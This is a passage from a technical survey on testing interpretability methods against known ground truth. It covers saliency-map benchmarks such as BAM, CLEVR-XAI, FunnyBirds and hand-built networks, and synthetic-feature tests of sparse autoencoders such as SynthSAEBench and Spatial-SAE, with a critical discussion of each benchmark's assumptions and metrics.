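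Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. The plain gradient did well on the second and third but poorly on the first, so the ranking of methods depends on the score. Guided backpropagation kept outlining the dog even when the dog no longer helped the classifier. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient assigned much more heat to the added patch in over 80% of images. The third score is less reliable because equal outputs don't guarantee equal contributions. The optimised pixels may supply evidence for the scene that makes up for what they cover.

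Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was. They pasted it into every bamboo forest and into anywhere from zero to all nine of the other kinds of scene, and trained a scene classifier on each version. When the dog appeared in up to six kinds of scene, removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. With seven or more, the loss was at most two points. The networks' reliance on the dog fell in a single step even though the dog became less informative gradually, which a designer who had looked only at the dataset would not have predicted.

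### Questions about coloured solids

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used visual question answering to get a mask for each prediction. In this task, a network receives a picture and a question about it. Each picture shows three to ten simple solids on a grey surface, and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" concerns just one of them. The mask depends on the question, so a method that outlines every object scores badly.

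Their network, trained in the ordinary way, answered 98.2% of 39,761 such questions correctly. On the correct answers, the mean mass accuracy (the share of heat inside the mask) was:

| Method | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 |

Grad-CAM and deconvolution performed by far the worst. Arras and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's result to the way it averages gradients over the whole image. Object size may also matter, since Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse and the solids are much smaller than BAM's pasted objects.

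These scores are upper estimates because Arras and colleagues tried many settings of each method, including ten ways of merging the three colour channels, and reported whichever scored best on the benchmark itself. Changing the baseline from the dataset's average colour to the usual black image lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.71 to 0.27. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also identifies heatmap processing and the choice of which model output to explain as major influences on benchmark results. Samek also helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which is another reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

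The argument that the network relies on the target object has two parts. First, the grey surface is the same in every picture, so it carries no information about the answer. Second, when Arras and colleagues used only questions about colour, whose answers are visible only on the target, the scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02. They conclude that the network focuses on the target whatever the question. The first part is sound, but the second is circular because it uses the heatmaps to validate the masks meant to test them. Recolouring one object at a time and recording whether the answer changed would have been a direct test.

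One reason to want that test is that a network may have to compare the tiny cyan sphere with the other objects to find it. Integrated gradients placed 71% of its heat on the target and over 90% on objects of any kind, so about a fifth fell on other objects. That fifth could be an error, or it could accurately reflect the comparison.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures the importance of each bird part on the trained network instead of inferring it from the dataset's design. The researchers render 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and can render any bird again with one part removed. The importance of that part is the resulting drop in the network's output. An explanation does well if the importance it assigns to each part correlates with these drops.

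Hesse and colleagues include birds with missing parts in the training set so that the altered pictures resemble the network's training data. For such a bird, every species that has all the remaining parts counts as a correct answer. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, a later paper by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, extends the idea by training a classifier on images with one patch deleted and testing it on the same kind of image.

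This design is the most convincing of those that use trained networks, because it doesn't have to assume that the network learned the intended cue. It still assumes, as Hesse and colleagues state, that each part contributes separately. That assumption fails when parts can substitute for each other.

Another FunnyBirds test does depend on the design. For each species, the researchers know which sets of parts are sufficient to identify it. They score an explanation by its overlap with the most favourable set:

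$$CSDC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_i \frac{|P_n \cap S_{n,i}|}{|S_{n,i}|}$$

Here $P_n$ is the set of parts the explanation marks as important in image $n$, and $S_{n,1}, S_{n,2}, \dots$ are the sufficient sets. An accurate network has to use at least one of these sets, but the formula doesn't depend on which. Suppose the beak and tail are enough to identify a species, and so are the wings and feet. An explanation that names the beak and tail gets a full score even if the network uses only the wings and feet.

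### Shapes on busy backgrounds

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (May 2026) drew circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures. All six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not appear in training. Four different networks reached about 99% accuracy. From this, the researchers conclude that the networks classify by the shape and that any heat on the background in a class activation map (CAM) is an error.

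The conclusion is right about background far from the shape, which can't predict the label. It is less informative about which pixels of the shape matter, since a corner may be enough to rule out a circle. It is doubtful for empty shapes, because a network may have to respond to the background inside the outline to distinguish an empty circle from a filled one.

Domeniconi and colleagues used the masks to test evaluation scores rather than attribution methods. They checked how well several scores that need no mask correlated with a heatmap's similarity to the true mask. The widely used Average Drop, which measures how much the class probability falls when only the highlighted pixels remain, correlated least. On ordinary photographs, a heatmap that was 0.5 almost everywhere scored about as well on Average Drop as real methods did. Their own composite score, ARCC, correlated best on the shapes,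 but on FunnyBirds it did no better than ROAD, one of its three components.

### A planted cue that the network ignored

A network can reach perfect accuracy without using every feature planted in its training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *AttributionLab* with a dataset of two images, one for each class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left corner. The second had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right corner. A trained network classified both images correctly. When the objects were shown separately, it was still 100% accurate on the ones near the corners but only 50% accurate, which is chance, on the ones in the centre. A mask covering both objects would therefore have been wrong as ground truth for this network.

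The experiment used only two training images, far fewer than any real benchmark has, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Larger datasets can rule out some shortcuts by varying the cues independently, as BAM does with objects and scenes. A network that is accurate on every combination has to respond correctly when one cue changes and the other stays the same. This constrains how the network responds to whole objects, but it could use the individual pixels in many different ways and still give the same response.

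In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) trained networks on images of circles, squares and crosses. Each image's label was a weighted sum of how many of each shape appeared. They argue that a network that predicts the label well must have learned the weights, which can therefore serve as the true importance of the shapes. That is plausible for adding or removing a whole circle, but the weights don't determine the importance of each pixel in the circle. They then checked their ground truth against LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs for partly covered images. They chose LIME partly because it is widely used and cited, but this check relies on the accuracy of the kind of method the dataset is meant to test.

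### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem by constructing the network as well. In their main task, an image contains four speckled patches, each a different colour, on a dark grey background. The network has to name the colour with the most pixels.

It first detects colours, using only additions and ReLUs. For a whole number $x$, such as the red value of a pixel, the network computes

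$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

which is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. To recognise exactly $N$, it subtracts one such test from another:

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For $N = 5$, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, while an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. A pixel has the colour $(R, G, B)$ only if all three values match, so the detector is

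$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

Further layers add up the detections for each colour. The four totals are the class scores, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. The ground truth is +1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of the other three colours and 0 for the background.

For example, suppose an image has 12 red pixels, 9 blue, 7 green and 4 yellow. The probability of "red" is

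$$\frac{e^{12}}{e^{12}+e^{9}+e^{7}+e^{4}} \approx 0.946$$

Turning one background pixel into a coloured one has the following effect:

| New pixel | Mask value | Probability of "red" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +1 | 0.980 | +0.033 |
| Blue | −1 | 0.875 | −0.071 |
| Green | −1 | 0.936 | −0.010 |
| Yellow | −1 | 0.946 | −0.0005 |

The signs in the mask are right, but the sizes are simplified. A blue pixel reduces the probability of red about seven times as much as a green one, because blue is the second most likely class. If the method explains the raw score for red, before the softmax, the blue, green and yellow pixels contribute nothing.

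Zhang and colleagues count a method as passing if its F1 score against the mask is at least 0.5. DeepSHAP, which compares the activations for an image with those for a baseline, passed when they ignored the signs of its attributions. It failed when they scored positive and negative pixels separately, because it found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. LIME passed or failed depending on which software divided the image into regions. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour as the baseline.

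The failure with black is partly a result of the design. Trained networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, and Zhang and colleagues imitated this by adding channels that respond to any unexpected colour, including black, and feed randomly into the later layers. But Arras and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a trained network, so it isn't just an artefact of the design.

Zhang and colleagues also used the extra channels to check the common practice of testing heatmaps by deleting or inserting pixels. They ranked eight attribution methods by F1 and compared that ranking with the rankings from three such tests. With the channels active, the rank correlations were 0.02 for inserting pixels, 0.47 for deleting them and 0.65 for Sensitivity-N, which removes random groups of pixels. Without the channels, they rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. Eight methods are too few for precise correlations,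 but all three tests became less accurate when the altered images were unfamiliar to the network. FunnyBirds avoids this problem through its training set.

### Logical rules as ground truth

Counting colours requires no interaction between different parts of the image. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built a convolutional classifier that applies logical rules. Its images are 3 × 3 grids of small patterns, and its classes depend on which patterns appear at which positions. With activations limited to between 0 and 1, each rule needs very few weights:

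- A OR B adds the two inputs.
- A AND B adds them and subtracts 1.
- NOT A subtracts the input from 1.

One class requires exactly one of two patterns, A and B, which the network computes as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). If only A is present, both halves are 1 and the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If both patterns are present, the second half is 0, and so is the result.

Brandt and colleagues derive a ground truth by tracing influence backwards from the output. AND and NOT pass their full influence to every input, while OR divides it among the inputs that are active. They score heatmaps with a measure called correctness, which averages versions of precision and recall for positive and negative pixels. Integrated gradients scored highest of 14 methods, at 0.94, followed by the gradient multiplied by the input at 0.90. Grad-CAM scored 0.46 and LIME 0.41.

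The two best results need some caution because the winning methods resemble the definition of the correct answer. For pixels that count in favour of a class, Brandt and colleagues multiply the traced influence by the pixel's value, and both methods also multiply by the input. A black baseline also suits this network because black means that a pattern is absent.

The final version, *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), adds a hand-built vision transformer. It reports four weaknesses of widely used methods, and the 2023 convolutional network shows how each can arise. The group presented *BEAM* at the ICPR conference in August 2026.

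Methods are not equally accurate on positive and negative pixels. In the 2023 tests, guided backpropagation had a precision of 0.70 for positive pixels and 0.44 for negative ones, while SmoothGrad had 0.70 and 0.47. A benchmark that doesn't distinguish between the signs would not show this difference.

If a pattern affects the output only in the top left position, a second copy elsewhere has no effect. Grad-CAM still highlights both copies because it gives one weight to the whole channel that detects the pattern, while later layers determine which positions count.

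**Non-linear relations.** When a class requires exactly one of two patterns (one OR the other, but NOT both), Brandt and colleagues want the explanation to show the absent pattern as well as the present one. Only deconvolution, LIME and KernelSHAP did so, and only in part. Deconvolution did so for the wrong reason. It passes back only positive signals, so its explanation reflected that the absent pattern could have satisfied the OR, but not that its absence satisfied the NOT.

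Another class requires certain patterns to be missing from four positions. None of the methods fully showed this. Many of them pass nothing back through a ReLU whose output is zero, and a pattern's detector outputs zero when the pattern is missing. A user could not learn from such a heatmap that the model chose a bird species because the bird had no white throat.

### How far hand-built networks resemble trained ones

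One objection is that nobody uses networks like these. Brandt and colleagues concede that they gave up realism to obtain a known answer, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. However, Zhang and colleagues used a conventional architecture, with 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters in one version, and built some counting layers from irregular weights. They also showed similar faults in heatmaps from a trained VGG16, although nobody knows the correct heatmaps for that network.

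Their main reply is that if a method's designers present it as working on any convolutional network, one network where it fails is a counterexample. Passing the test doesn't show that a method works in general, so they offer the test only as a way to find faults. Yang and Kim make a related point about BAM, that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones.

The logical reply counters the claim that a method works on every network, but a user wants to know whether it works on a particular trained network. The assumption that constructed tests are easier is also questionable. In AttributionLab, the response to a colour value is a spike that falls from 1 to 0 when the value changes by a single step out of 255. Trained networks may seldom have such sharp responses, and gradient-based methods could fail on these spikes while working well elsewhere.

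It helps to compare results across the designs:

| Method | BAM | CLEVR-XAI, mass accuracy | AttributionLab | Logical rules, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | among the best | among the two worst | last of eight on exact masks, passes on blurred ones | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients | highlights a patch with no effect | 0.71, or 0.27 with a black baseline | passes only with the true background as baseline | 0.94 |
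| Guided backpropagation | changes little between classifiers | 0.58 | third of eight | 0.63 |

The ranking of methods changes from test to test. Grad-CAM's rank depends heavily on whether the test requires precise boundaries, and it is a reasonable choice for finding large objects. The choice of baseline for integrated gradients can matter more than the choice between methods, in both a trained and a hand-built network. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which did best on CLEVR-XAI, was also nearly perfect on a simpler AttributionLab task about counting white pixels, which gives the CLEVR-XAI result some independent support. A compromise between trained and hand-built networks is to train a network so that it contains a known circuit, as researchers have done with transformers.

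### Whether a pixel has one true contribution

Knowing every weight lets us compute the output for any input, but it doesn't determine how to divide that output among the pixels that produced it together. Three reasonable rules disagree even for a network with only two inputs, A and B, when both are present. The first removes each input in turn and records how much the output falls. The second is the tracing rule of Brandt and colleagues. The third is the Shapley value, which adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one causes.

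| Network | Removing one input | Tracing rule | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| A OR B | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

None of these answers is wrong. Removing an input shows what would happen without it, whereas the Shapley value divides the total among the inputs. Brandt and colleagues also had to choose between contributions to the correct class and to other classes, and between what pixels contributed and what they would have contributed if they had been different.

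Even the Shapley value is not unique, because it depends on the choice of what replaces a missing input. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between replacing the input with values that are likely given the remaining inputs and replacing it with values drawn independently of them.

Suppose a network outputs A, and the data always has B equal to A, with 0 and 1 equally common. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average. If the value replacing a removed input depends on the remaining input, A and B are each credited with ¼, because A can be inferred from B. If the replacement is independent of the remaining input, A gets the full ½ and B gets nothing. Liu and colleagues call the first result true to the data and the second true to the model, and they recommend the second for explaining why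 a model refused somebody a loan.

Removal, the tracing rule and the Shapley value with independent replacement all give zero to a pixel that the network ignores entirely. Heat on a second copy of a pattern, at a position with no connection to the output, is therefore an error under all three rules. Whether one pixel should get twice the heat of another, however, depends on the rule.

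## Synthetic activations with a known list of features

With a hand-built network, researchers know which pixels should matter. To test a sparse autoencoder they need a different known answer, the full list of features that make up an activation, and nobody has that list for a trained network. They can create one by leaving out the network and making the activations themselves:

1. Choose a dictionary of $N$ directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$, one for each feature.
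2. For each sample, pick a few features at random and give each a strength $c_i$. All other strengths are zero.
3. Add up the directions to get an artificial activation, $a = \sum_i c_i d_i$.
4. Train an SAE on many such activations, without giving it the dictionary, and compare its latents with the true features.

The design assumes that an activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. SAEs depend on the same assumption. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so they overlap. This overlap, known as superposition, is a large part of why the features are difficult to recover.

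### Three features in two dimensions

Two scores are in common use. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. For $L$ latents with decoder directions $w_j$ of length 1,

$$MCC = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j^{\top} d_i|$$

Support F1 measures whether latents are active on the right samples, without comparing directions. It is the average F1 score across latents, with each latent scored as a detector for its best-matching feature.

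Suppose there are three features in a plane, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and an SAE has learned latents at 0°, 10° and 120°. The absolute cosines are:

| | Feature 1 (0°) | Feature 2 (120°) | Feature 3 (240°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A (0°) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Latent B (10°) | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Latent C (120°) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The best pairing is A with 1, C with 2 and B with 3, so the MCC is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.64)/3 = 0.88. The SAE has still missed feature 3. Latent B is nearly a copy of A, and its cosine with feature 3 is negative, but the MCC uses the absolute value. The score is high because two random directions in a plane have an average absolute cosine of 0.64. In 768 dimensions the average is about 0.03, so a high MCC there is much stronger evidence that the SAE has found the features.

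Now suppose the SAE has all three directions exactly right, which gives an MCC of 1, and a latent is active when the activation extends more than 0.6 along its direction. Feature 1 occurs in ten samples at strength 1, six times alone and four times with feature 2. Alone, it gives a value of 1. With feature 2, which points partly the other way, it gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the latent stays off. Precision is 1, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.75. A threshold of 0.4 would solve this case. But if feature 1 had strength 0.5 and feature 2 had strength 1, the value would be zero, the same as for an empty sample, and no threshold could separate the two.

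The names of the scores vary. Choi and colleagues call the correlation between true and recovered strengths "MCC" and the score for directions "decoder cosine similarity".

### SynthSAEBench

Most synthetic tests of SAEs used a handful of independent features, or a setup that nobody else used. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, proposed a large standard version with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It models three properties that they expect real features to have:

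- **Superposition.** On average, a feature's closest neighbour has an absolute cosine of 0.15 with it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model.
- **Correlation.** For each sample, the program draws one normally distributed number $g_i$ per feature, with slight correlations between features. Feature $i$ is active if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold that it passes with the intended probability $p_i$. Features with correlated numbers therefore tend to occur together.
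- **Hierarchy.** The program arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, in which each parent has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of a parent is active at a time.

The commonest features have a base probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. About 34 are active in an average sample.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs of SAE with 4,096 latents each. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best on both scores, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but matched the features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs fell in between and were nearly equivalent. This pattern held when they changed the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy. But the oldest design, which uses a simple penalty on the sum of activations,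 had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely.

The Matching Pursuit result is the most informative because it shows how good reconstruction can mislead. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, it reconstructed the activations better, but its MCC and F1 fell. The other designs reconstructed the activations less well. With so many overlapping directions available, a flexible search can find wrong ones that add up to nearly the right vector. Nobody could have established this on a real network, where the right directions are unknown.

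The benchmark also reproduces problems that researchers had already seen with SAEs on language models. Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. Klotz and colleagues found the same kind of gap between SAEs and probes on CUB.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training are the bottleneck, rather than the linear representation hypothesis, which holds here by construction. That is right for this dataset, but part of the failure comes from the width they chose. An SAE with 4,096 latents can't give each of 16,384 features its own latent, and training for low reconstruction error encourages it to mix several features in one latent. They made the SAEs narrow on purpose, because real networks probably have more features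 than any SAE has latents, and they regard the mixing as part of the problem to solve. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes an experiment with as many latents as features, which removes this obstacle.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Anthropic's model Claude, working on the benchmark overnight, raised F1 to 0.95, above the earlier 0.88. Within another day, with some human input, it matched the probes at 0.97. The post's discussion raises the suspicion that many of the gains come from over-optimising for this one synthetic model, and proposes testing on a range of models with different properties.

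### How much depends on the settings

That suspicion is reasonable, because recovery can depend heavily on how the synthetic data is set up. Choi and colleagues varied the number of true features from 3,072 to 12,288, again in 768 dimensions, and also varied how uneven the features' frequencies were. With equal frequencies, the similarity between a TopK SAE's directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. For a standard ReLU SAE, it fell from 0.98 to 0.37. Uneven frequencies also made recovery worse.

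The ranking of SAE designs also depends on the synthetic dataset. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions and used SAEs with the right number of latents and the right number active. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. Matryoshka had the best results on another synthetic dataset, and nobody knows which dataset is closer to a real network.

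Choi and colleagues also found two separate sources of error, the SAE's encoder and its learned dictionary. The encoder computes all the strengths in a single pass. When they kept the dictionary and optimised the strengths for each sample instead, the correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for the ReLU SAE with 3,072 features. This didn't help where the dictionary was wrong. ConSDL, which optimises the strengths this way throughout training, recovered nearly everything in all 16 settings.

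Across these settings, methods whose dictionaries agreed more between training runs also recovered the true directions better (a correlation of 0.90). Researchers can therefore use agreement between runs as indirect evidence of recovery in a real network, where they can't measure recovery itself. The evidence is limited because a method with a consistent bias would make the same mistake in every run.

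### Checking the benchmarks themselves

Researchers can also use known features to test the scores they rely on when the features are unknown. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared three such scores with the MCC. Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few latents, did reasonably well. Its rank correlation with the MCC was between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs could be expected to cover. However, with 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the score can't distinguish good SAEs from better ones.

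Targeted Probe Perturbation deletes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class and checks whether probes for related classes are affected less. At its usual setting, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the MCC. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a probe on data in which two concepts always occur together, deletes the latents for the unwanted concept and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Chanin included an artificial SAE with exactly the right features, but it scored lower on this metric than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, so the metric is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the true features.

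### Collages of known objects

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, put a real network back into the experiment. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and ran them through pretrained vision networks. They then trained an SAE on the resulting activations, with exactly as many latents as there were objects. For each object $j$ they looked for the latent $i$ and threshold $\lambda$ that best predict whether it is in the picture:

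$$\text{Accuracy}_j = \max_{\lambda,\, i} P\big((z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the latent's activation and $y_j$ indicates whether the object is present. TopK SAEs averaged 0.81 to 0.83 across 12 such datasets, depending on the network, while the paper's own design, A-SAE, averaged 0.95 to 0.96. A-SAE requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or of cluster centres that summarise them.

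The lower figures are less impressive than they look, because any one object is missing from most collages. If all objects are equally common, a latent that is never active is right 56% of the time with nine objects and 80% with twenty. The gap between the designs is still large. But the known answer describes what is in the pictures, so a low score could also mean that the network doesn't distinguish two of the gems. A-SAE's high scores suggest that this was rarely the problem. A bigger limitation is that the number of latents matches the number of objects, since nobody knows the right number for ordinary photographs.

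Fel and colleagues also compared dictionaries with the last-layer weights for each class, which are known directions in any classifier. For a ConvNeXt network, the best-aligned directions in a TopK SAE had an average similarity of only 0.17 with these weights, regardless of dictionary size. A relaxed version of A-SAE reached 0.56. The network certainly uses these directions, but the test covers only the final step of its computation.

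### Coding each patch separately

Synthetic data and human labels have so far tested mostly different methods. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) applied both to the same SAEs. It studies a common fault of SAEs trained on image patches, in which, for example, a latent for grass is active on some patches of a lawn but not on others, or several latents are each active on a different part of the lawn.

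They trace this to an assumption in the training objective. An SAE pays a reconstruction cost and a sparsity cost $\mathcal{R}(z_i)$ for the code $z_i$ of each patch, and adds these up. In Bayesian terms, minimising the total amounts to finding the most probable codes when their prior probability is

$$p(Z) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_i \mathcal{R}(z_i)\Big) = \prod_i \exp\big(-\lambda \mathcal{R}(z_i)\big)$$

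A product of separate terms means that the patches are independent, and shuffling the patches of every image would not change the cost. But Mencattini and colleagues found that in real activations, a patch's true neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits each code into a smooth part $s_i$, which should resemble that of neighbouring patches, and a local part $r_i$ for edges and small objects. The training objective gains the terms

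$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{\{i,j\}} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2 + \kappa \sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert^2 - \sum_{\{i,j\}} \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\{i,j\}$ runs over neighbouring patches, $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\kappa$ is a constant that keeps the local terms from falling below zero. For example, on a strip of four patches, a latent could have the activations 1, 1, 0, 0 or 1, 0, 1, 0. The sparsity cost is the same for both. The squared differences between neighbours add up to 1 for the connected pattern and 3 for the broken one, so the smooth part favours the connected pattern.

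On real images, the encoder has to infer the smooth and local parts of each patch. It estimates the smooth part using only the neighbouring patches, then encodes the remainder as the local part.

### Spatial-SAE on synthetic data

For the synthetic test, Mencattini and colleagues placed 256 known features on a 16 × 16 grid. They made the smooth part by blurring random noise across the grid and keeping the higher values, and the local part from small spots with a chequerboard pattern. They tested 60 combinations of blurring, area covered and spot size with five random seeds each, giving 300 comparisons for each type of SAE. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE beat a standard SAE.

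| SAE type | Directions (MCC) | Support F1 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

The paper summarises this as better concept recovery in 288 of 300 settings, which is the average over the four types.

The comparison favored Spatial-SAE, which received the smooth and local parts of the data separately, while the standard SAE received only their sum. In a further test with TopK, an SAE with separate inputs but no spatial penalty beat the standard SAE on F1 in 98% of 159 settings. A fairer test of the penalty is to add it to an SAE that already has the separate inputs. This raised F1 in 85% of settings at the penalty strength used in the table, 91% at a weaker strength and 79% at a stronger one. The spatial assumption therefore helps on these data, but less than the 288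 wins suggest.

### Spatial-SAE on labelled photographs

The second test used ADE20K photographs and the activations of DINOv2. Spatial-SAE had to infer the two parts here, so this comparison doesn't have the same problem. For each class, Mencattini and colleagues found the latent whose active patches best matched the human masks and divided its F1 by that of a linear probe. This normalisation allows for classes that are hard to read from DINOv2 at all, and they left out classes on which the probe's F1 was 0.6 or less. With about 16 latents active per patch, the results in per cent were:

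| SAE type | Normalised F1, standard | Normalised F1, Spatial-SAE | Variance explained, standard | Variance explained, Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 | 65.4 | 70.4 | 52.4 |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 | 60.3 | 69.2 | 52.4 |
| ReLU | 50.5 | 55.5 | 53.7 | 39.1 |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 | 56.7 | 52.2 | 41.4 |

They also measured region coherence, which is how much more similar two patches' codes are when the patches lie in the same labelled region than when they lie the same distance apart in different regions. For TopK, it rose from 15.5 to 25.9.

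Calculating each class's F1 score only on images that contain the class inflates the scores of both kinds of SAE. For example, a latent for "ceiling" that is also active on pale walls loses points for the walls only in photographs that show a ceiling.

The loss in reconstruction accuracy is large. Mencattini and colleagues regard it as an expected consequence of learning clearer features, citing *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026). According to that paper, an SAE with a fixed number of active latents can sometimes reconstruct activations better by mixing several concepts in one latent, so the best reconstruction need not come from the clearest features. The Matching Pursuit results on SynthSAEBench support this. But the trade-off doesn't show that every loss in reconstruction makes features clearer, and some of what Spatial-SAE discards may be real detail. Its disadvantage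 was greatest for patterns that change quickly from patch to patch.

Comparing the SAEs at equal reconstruction makes the gain look smaller. A standard TopK SAE with 8 active latents and a Spatial-SAE with 64 both explained 61.1% of the variance, with normalised F1 scores of 58.0 and 61.0. Spatial-SAE led by three points instead of eight, and it used eight times as many active latents.

### Whether the two tests confirm each other

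Agreement between two tests is the strongest evidence when they would go wrong for different reasons. The synthetic test has exact features but invented data, while ADE20K has real activations but only human labels. However, a method that makes latents smoother has an advantage on both tests, because the generator produces mostly connected patches of activity and human masks are mostly connected regions. It has this advantage whether or not DINOv2 represents its concepts as connected regions.

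The results confirm this advantage. As a control, Mencattini and colleagues applied a smoothness penalty to an ordinary single code with no local part. At its best strength, this reached a normalised F1 of 66.0, slightly above the 65.4 of the main result, although it explained only 41.9% of the variance. Region coherence is even easier to raise. When they made the penalty in Spatial-SAE ten times stronger than its best setting for F1, coherence rose by a median of 16 points while normalised F1 fell by 43. Coherence on its own is therefore weak evidence of good features. The fall in F1 also shows that smoothness improves the match to the masks only up to a point. At the modest strength used for the main results, the two-part code beat the single smoothed code in all 14 matched comparisons.

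Mencattini and colleagues did not sample the synthetic data from the exact distribution that Spatial-SAE assumes, so the test isn't strictly circular, although the data still have a smooth part and an alternating local part, as the method does. They also repeated the labelled test on COCO-Stuff without changing any settings, and normalised F1 rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points. This is good evidence that they hadn't merely tuned the method to ADE20K. But repeating the test doesn't remove the preference for connected regions, which may be stronger in COCO-Stuff because of its patch-by-patch labelling.

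They also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate each latent from the seven images that activated it most, without telling the model which SAE the latent came from. The model rated how completely and tightly the active area covered an object, which again favours filled-in regions. It also rated whether the seven images showed the same concept. This second rating is more independent evidence because it depends much less on smoothness. It improved for all four SAE types on both datasets, though the gains on COCO-Stuff were modest, between 0.14 and 0.73 on a ten-point scale.

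Labels for things that don't form smooth regions would be a harder test. Fences, wires and lettering are thin or broken up, and the parts of a small object may each occupy a single patch. The part labels in ADE20K and CUB would also work. If Spatial-SAE matched such labels as well as a standard SAE does, it would be easier to attribute its gains on lawns and ceilings to better features. If it did worse, researchers would know what the lost reconstruction contained. Edited images like those of Klotz and colleagues would also help, since they test what a latent responds to rather than how neatly it fills a region.

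The synthetic generator could provide a similar control with its blurring set to zero, though the lowest setting in the experiments was 4. Without blurring, neighbouring patches are no more likely than distant ones to share a feature, so the spatial assumption is false. Results on this data would show how much performance Spatial-SAE loses when a network's features are scattered.

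## Transformers trained to contain a known circuit

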